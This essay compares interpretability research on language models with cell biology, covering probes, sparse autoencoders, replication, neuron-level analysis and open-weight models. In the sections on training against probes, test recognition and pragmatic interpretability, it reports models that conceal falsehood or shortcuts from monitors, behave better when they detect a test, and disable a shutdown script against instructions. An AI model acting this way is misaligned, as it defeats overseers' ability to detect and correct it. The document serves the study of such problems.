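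This led to a way to judge a prediction without a new experiment, by measuring how far the predicted response is from the nearest response in the training data. Predictions tend to be less accurate as this distance grows, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.81. A biologist can therefore act on the predictions close to the training data and measure the other responses in the laboratory.

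## How neural networks differ from cells, and which checks that affects

Ablating a feature in a language model is like silencing a gene in a T cell, but a network differs greatly from a cell. Some laboratory checks are therefore trivial in a network, some are harder to interpret, and a few have no counterpart.

### Exact measurements and ambiguous explanations

Software can read every activation in a neural network exactly, whereas sequencing misses some of a cell's RNA and destroys the cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers can set any activation as precisely as they like and repeat an experiment perfectly. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell of the body. Yet researchers still can't work out from the activations how a language model reaches most of its answers.

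Reading the same activation in a neural network twice gives the same number, so checks against measurement noise are almost pointless. Researchers also don't need to confirm that setting F to zero has set it to zero.

More precise data don't help when two explanations fit equally well. Take a badly built dataset in which every false statement mentions Rome and no true statement does. Let f be 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and let r be 1 if the statement mentions Rome and 0 if it doesn't. If the activations carry both properties, a probe can compute

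score = a × f + b × r.

In this dataset f always equals r, so every choice with a + b = 1 sorts the statements perfectly. The probe with a = 1 and b = 0 detects falsehood, and the one with a = 0 and b = 1 detects the word "Rome". More statements of the same kind would not distinguish the two probes, but "The Colosseum is in Rome" would. It is true and mentions Rome, so its score is b, which is 0 for the first probe and 1 for the second.

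*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification and distinguishes it from overdetermination, which comes from redundant routes through the network. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing only some kinds of explanation, such as the simplest, but for overdetermination they need more targeted interventions, such as ablating two parts together.

Exact measurement makes disagreements easier to trace. Two laboratories may disagree about gene A because their cells happened to differ, but if two teams run the same network on the same statements and disagree about F, the cause must be their methods or their interpretation.

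Newer models weaken this advantage. They write long chains of reasoning, use tools and choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists this among the reasons complete reverse engineering still seems far off. If a model gives a false answer in 30% of runs, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. With 2,000 runs, it falls to about 1 point. Researchers therefore need repeated measurements again, although running a model 2,000 times costs far less than recruiting 2,000 blood donors.

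### When two features are the same feature

A gene's DNA sequence doesn't depend on who finds the gene or how, so two laboratories using different guides against gene A can check that both guides match that gene. Before they start, they can also search the rest of the genome for similar sequences to list possible off-target sites.

A feature from a sparse autoencoder is a direction that one method found with particular settings, and it has no such address. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The researcher's choice of autoencoder size therefore partly determines which features are available to study, and the random seed has a similar effect.

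Replication is therefore harder, because researchers first need a rule for deciding whether they have found F again. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical. Even at a cosine of 0.8, removing F from the other direction takes away only 0.8², or 64%, of its squared length, and the remaining 36% might be enough to preserve the effect on the model's answer. Two teams should agree on a threshold in advance and check that ablating either direction has the same effect.

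Off-target effects are also harder to define in a neural network. A biologist can count how many other genes changed, but a list of the other features that changed comes from the same method that produced F. Side effects on the model's answers are a safer measure, since they don't depend on the choice of autoencoder.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for a part of the network and for the property that the part represents. Two teams might agree that a model represents falsehood but identify different directions in its activations as the part that represents it. They would then have replicated the claim about the property but not the claim about the part.

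Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any one level as the only real one. A claim may hold at a different level from the one where the researcher first made it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual autoencoder features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, so a claim about a group of features could replicate even if a claim about a single feature, such as F, did not.

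The best objection to this contrast between genes and features is that a network's neurons also exist before anyone applies a method. Researchers largely gave up on studying single neurons because a typical one responds to unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that they gave up too soon. According to Cammarata, much of the evidence that neurons are too tangled to interpret came from InceptionV1, an old image model with flaws that later designs happened to fix.

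Evidence from language models supports this too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and those about the Gospel of John, and adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

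If these results hold up, "layer 28, neuron 2760" can serve as an address within one network, much as a sequence identifies a gene. Two teams could be sure they had tested the same part, and a list of off-target effects would have a fixed set of entries. But the address wouldn't show what the neuron means. For example, an automated description of what activates the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a claim about falsehood may concern a group of neurons that researchers need some method to select. Neuron numbering is also arbitrary, so the address means nothing in a separately trained network.

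### What population a network represents

Results from ten donors can support a claim about people in general partly because people share ancestors. Nearly everyone inherits gene A and the DNA site where its protein binds, so a mechanism found in one person's T cells probably exists in other people's too, and often in mice.

A population of networks is easy to define only when researchers train copies with the same recipe and different random seeds, as they did with the ten copies of each small Pythia model. Suppose all ten copies of one size each contain a direction that passes the tests for F. If a share p of all networks from this recipe had such a direction, the chance of finding one in all ten copies would be p¹⁰. That chance is below 5% when p is below 0.74, so a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 74% of networks from this recipe have F.

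The calculation doesn't apply to Llama or Claude, which were trained with other recipes. Adding models from ten companies doesn't solve the problem, because nobody drew these models at random from a larger population, and the models people use next year may not resemble them. A p-value that treats the models as a random sample therefore has no clear meaning, although success in many different models is still better evidence than success in one.

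Shared ancestry also lets biologists use conservation as a sign of function, because useless DNA drifts as mutations build up. The nearest equivalent in a network is a part that stays the same during further training, but such a part may be unused, because training barely changes a weight that has no effect on the model's errors. A training method that steadily shrinks every weight would give a better test, since it would maintain only the weights that reduce errors.

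This difference can be overstated, because networks are often related and biological samples are often unrepresentative. All K562 cells descend from the leukaemia of a single patient, and biologists still use them to study gene regulation in general. Most language models are transformers that learned from overlapping collections of text, and many are further-trained versions of the same base model that inherit its weights directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares such versions with their base models and reports that the extra training reuses functions that neurons already had. A finding about a base model therefore has a good chance of applying to the models trained from it.

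Any similarity between unrelated models has to come from convergence, as when octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes with lenses. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training stages and model sizes while the parts that carried it out changed. This is a reason to expect some claims about algorithms to carry over to other models, but researchers have to test each one because small networks can learn different algorithms for the same task.

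### Networks trained against the measure

Measuring gene A in a T cell doesn't teach the cell to hide it. A developer, by contrast, can use the reading from a probe to train the network that the probe inspects. Suppose the developer penalises a model whenever F is strong while it gives an answer:

loss = task error + λ × strength of F,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by asserting fewer falsehoods or by representing falsehood in a direction that F doesn't cover. F gets weaker in both cases, so the probe can't tell honesty from concealment. Any earlier calibration of the probe also stops applying, because it came from models trained without the penalty.

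Something similar can happen to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report from October 2026, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a model that wrote less about its shortcuts under such a penalty but did not take fewer of them.

Developers can avoid this by keeping the probe out of training, but even choosing between finished models can favor those the probe misses. Suppose a company trains five versions of a model, all of which lie, and a probe has a 90% chance of detecting each one. If the errors are independent, the probability that the probe misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A company that releases whichever version passes may therefore release one that lies.

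Biologists know this problem from drug resistance. An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on, and the resistant ones multiply. Diagnostic tests can likewise favor the bacteria they miss. In 2006, Swedish researchers discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the piece of DNA that two widely used tests detected. Infected people tested negative, went untreated and passed it on. The strain was more common in regions that relied on those tests than in regions that used a different one. Manufacturers responded with tests that target a second piece of DNA.

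Training can get around a check faster and more directly than evolution can. Mutations are random, and selection favours only the ones that happen to help. The usual training procedure calculates how to change each weight to lower the penalty, so it can find a way around a probe within a single training run. A second probe helps, as the second DNA target did, but only if the developer doesn't train against it too. Independent methods are therefore more valuable for networks than for most cells, and someone has to keep at least one of them out of training and repeat the calibration for each new model.

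A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's post says Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests Anthropic had used on earlier models. The model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Cells also behave differently in a dish than in the body, for example when the growth medium lacks a nutrient, but they have no information about the experimenter's purpose.

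Behavioural tests and blind audits are therefore less reliable for networks. Subtracting a direction could cause bad behaviour directly, so the correction also needs a control. Google DeepMind regards ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One control is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If these also raised the rate to 8%, the model's recognition of the test would no longer explain the result.

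### Models that are replaced within months

Biologists have worked with K562 cells since the 1970s, but a leading language model may be surpassed within a few months, and outsiders usually can't examine its activations. The nearest substitutes are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag also depends on the skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a longer gap for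 cybersecurity.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, but benchmarks measure only a model's answers, and models with equal scores may work differently. Finding F in Kimi is therefore only weak evidence that Claude has it, even though a lag of 93 days would otherwise be short enough for many research projects. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same doubt about the new results on neurons, since outsiders don't know whether those results apply to company models with unpublished designs.

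Downloading the weights also doesn't let anyone repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists several families that do come with data and code, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. Kimi is not among them. What outsiders can replicate thus depends on the claim:

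| Claim | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro uses F when it judges statements | Every measurement and ablation, on the same weights |
| Networks trained with this recipe develop F | The training itself, but only for families with published data and code |
| Claude Fable 5.2 uses F when it judges statements | Tests of the model's answers, but no test of its activations |

A company could test claims about its closed models by running an outside team's code on its own computers. The outside team would specify the statements, ablations and predicted effects in advance, and the company would return the results without releasing the weights. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the code on the right model.

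Although AI models are replaced quickly, a team could spend three years on a model from 2023 and learn something that applies to its successors, if the same mechanisms recur in each generation. Old weights can also be stored unchanged, whereas cell lines pick up mutations as they divide. But some properties change quickly between models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A safety method that relied on reading that reasoning would have become less dependable. Researchers should therefore treat the claim that a finding carries over as a prediction, and test it by rerunning the main experiment on each new model they can access.

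### Judging a method by what it can do

Some researchers conclude that interpretability research should focus less on finding the true parts of a network. Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse engineer networks completely, but now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach. The team starts with a practical goal for future AI systems, such as detecting deception, and chooses a measurable task on current models that should track progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

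The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. The team had judged them by how accurately they reproduced activations with few active features, but later could not say what a better score was good for. It learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

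In another project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

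Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey says its interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months, and less to its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work.

This approach has a precedent in medicine. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because trials could show that it worked. Using a practical task also avoids having to decide whether two features are the same, since researchers can directly test whether a tool detects lies in new data.

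The usual reply is that a tool can succeed for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The second paper by Shone and Dunlap examined a real case, models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A lower benchmark score would have looked like success, although someone might still be able to recover the knowledge. The cancer drug OTS167 likewise killed cells as its developers had hoped, but mainly by acting on something other than its intended target.

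A weakness of this reply is that it assumes understanding a tool makes the tool more reliable in new conditions. A similar idea did badly when it was tested with autoencoder probes. That test was incomplete, because giving a feature a plausible name is much less than knowing how the network uses it. Even so, defenders of mechanistic explanations need to show that an explanation predicts failures that more varied testing would have missed.

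The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans. Google DeepMind accepts correctly predicting the result of an intervention as a practical task, and its rule of trying simple methods first in effect requires baselines. A team can rely on a probe's measured success rate when it uses the probe on data similar to the test data. But if a failure would be serious and the conditions of use are hard to reproduce in testing, as with a model that might deceive its testers, the success rate isn't enough, and evidence about how the probe works becomes worth the effort of gathering.

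### Neuroscience or econometrics as a guide

The brains that neuroscientists study are more like neural networks than the cells that biologists study. Neuroscientists also began by looking for single units with clear meanings, such as neurons that respond to faces. Later work showed that information can be spread over many cells. Hu and colleagues note that researchers could still read details of an animal's task from the population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding those that individually responded to them. Ablating the most selective neurons in a neural network could therefore mislead a researcher, because the remaining neurons may still carry the information.

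*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging study in which several research groups received the same dataset and question but reported different results. Interpretability researchers could easily copy this design by giving several teams the same network and the same claim about F to test.

However, neuroscientists have had more success finding candidate mechanisms than confirming them. They can rarely disable thousands of identified parts one at a time, as cell biologists do with CRISPR. Common neuroscience methods also gave misleading results when applied to a fully understood computer chip. Some of the field's reforms, such as larger samples of people, address variation that matters less when a claim is about a single network.

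Economists, by contrast, often can't run an experiment, so they have to argue that their data support a causal claim. Two of their standard assumptions are easy to meet in a network. The first is that treating one unit doesn't affect another. This holds because separate runs of a network on fixed prompts don't influence each other. The second is that no factor that determines which units are treated also affects the outcome. A researcher meets this condition by ablating F on every statement and comparing each run with an unaltered run on the same statement.

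The difficulty is that, within each run, ablating one part can change what the others do, and removing F may remove something else as well. Econometric techniques for working without experiments help little with this. Lin and Liu want to borrow only economists' habit of stating assumptions. They acknowledge that this habit has not ended disputes among economists, but it has made clear what the disputes are about.

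Neuroscience is thus a better guide than cell biology to what an explanation might look like, and econometrics is a better guide to how a paper should state its claim. Cell biology has more to offer than either for testing many claims at once, because a cell's parts have fixed identities and experimenters can perturb thousands of them. How closely interpretability can follow that example depends partly on whether the recent findings about artificial neurons replicate. If these neurons turn out to be good units of explanation, researchers can screen them much as biologists screen genes. Otherwise, every large screen will depend on the method that supplied its list of features.
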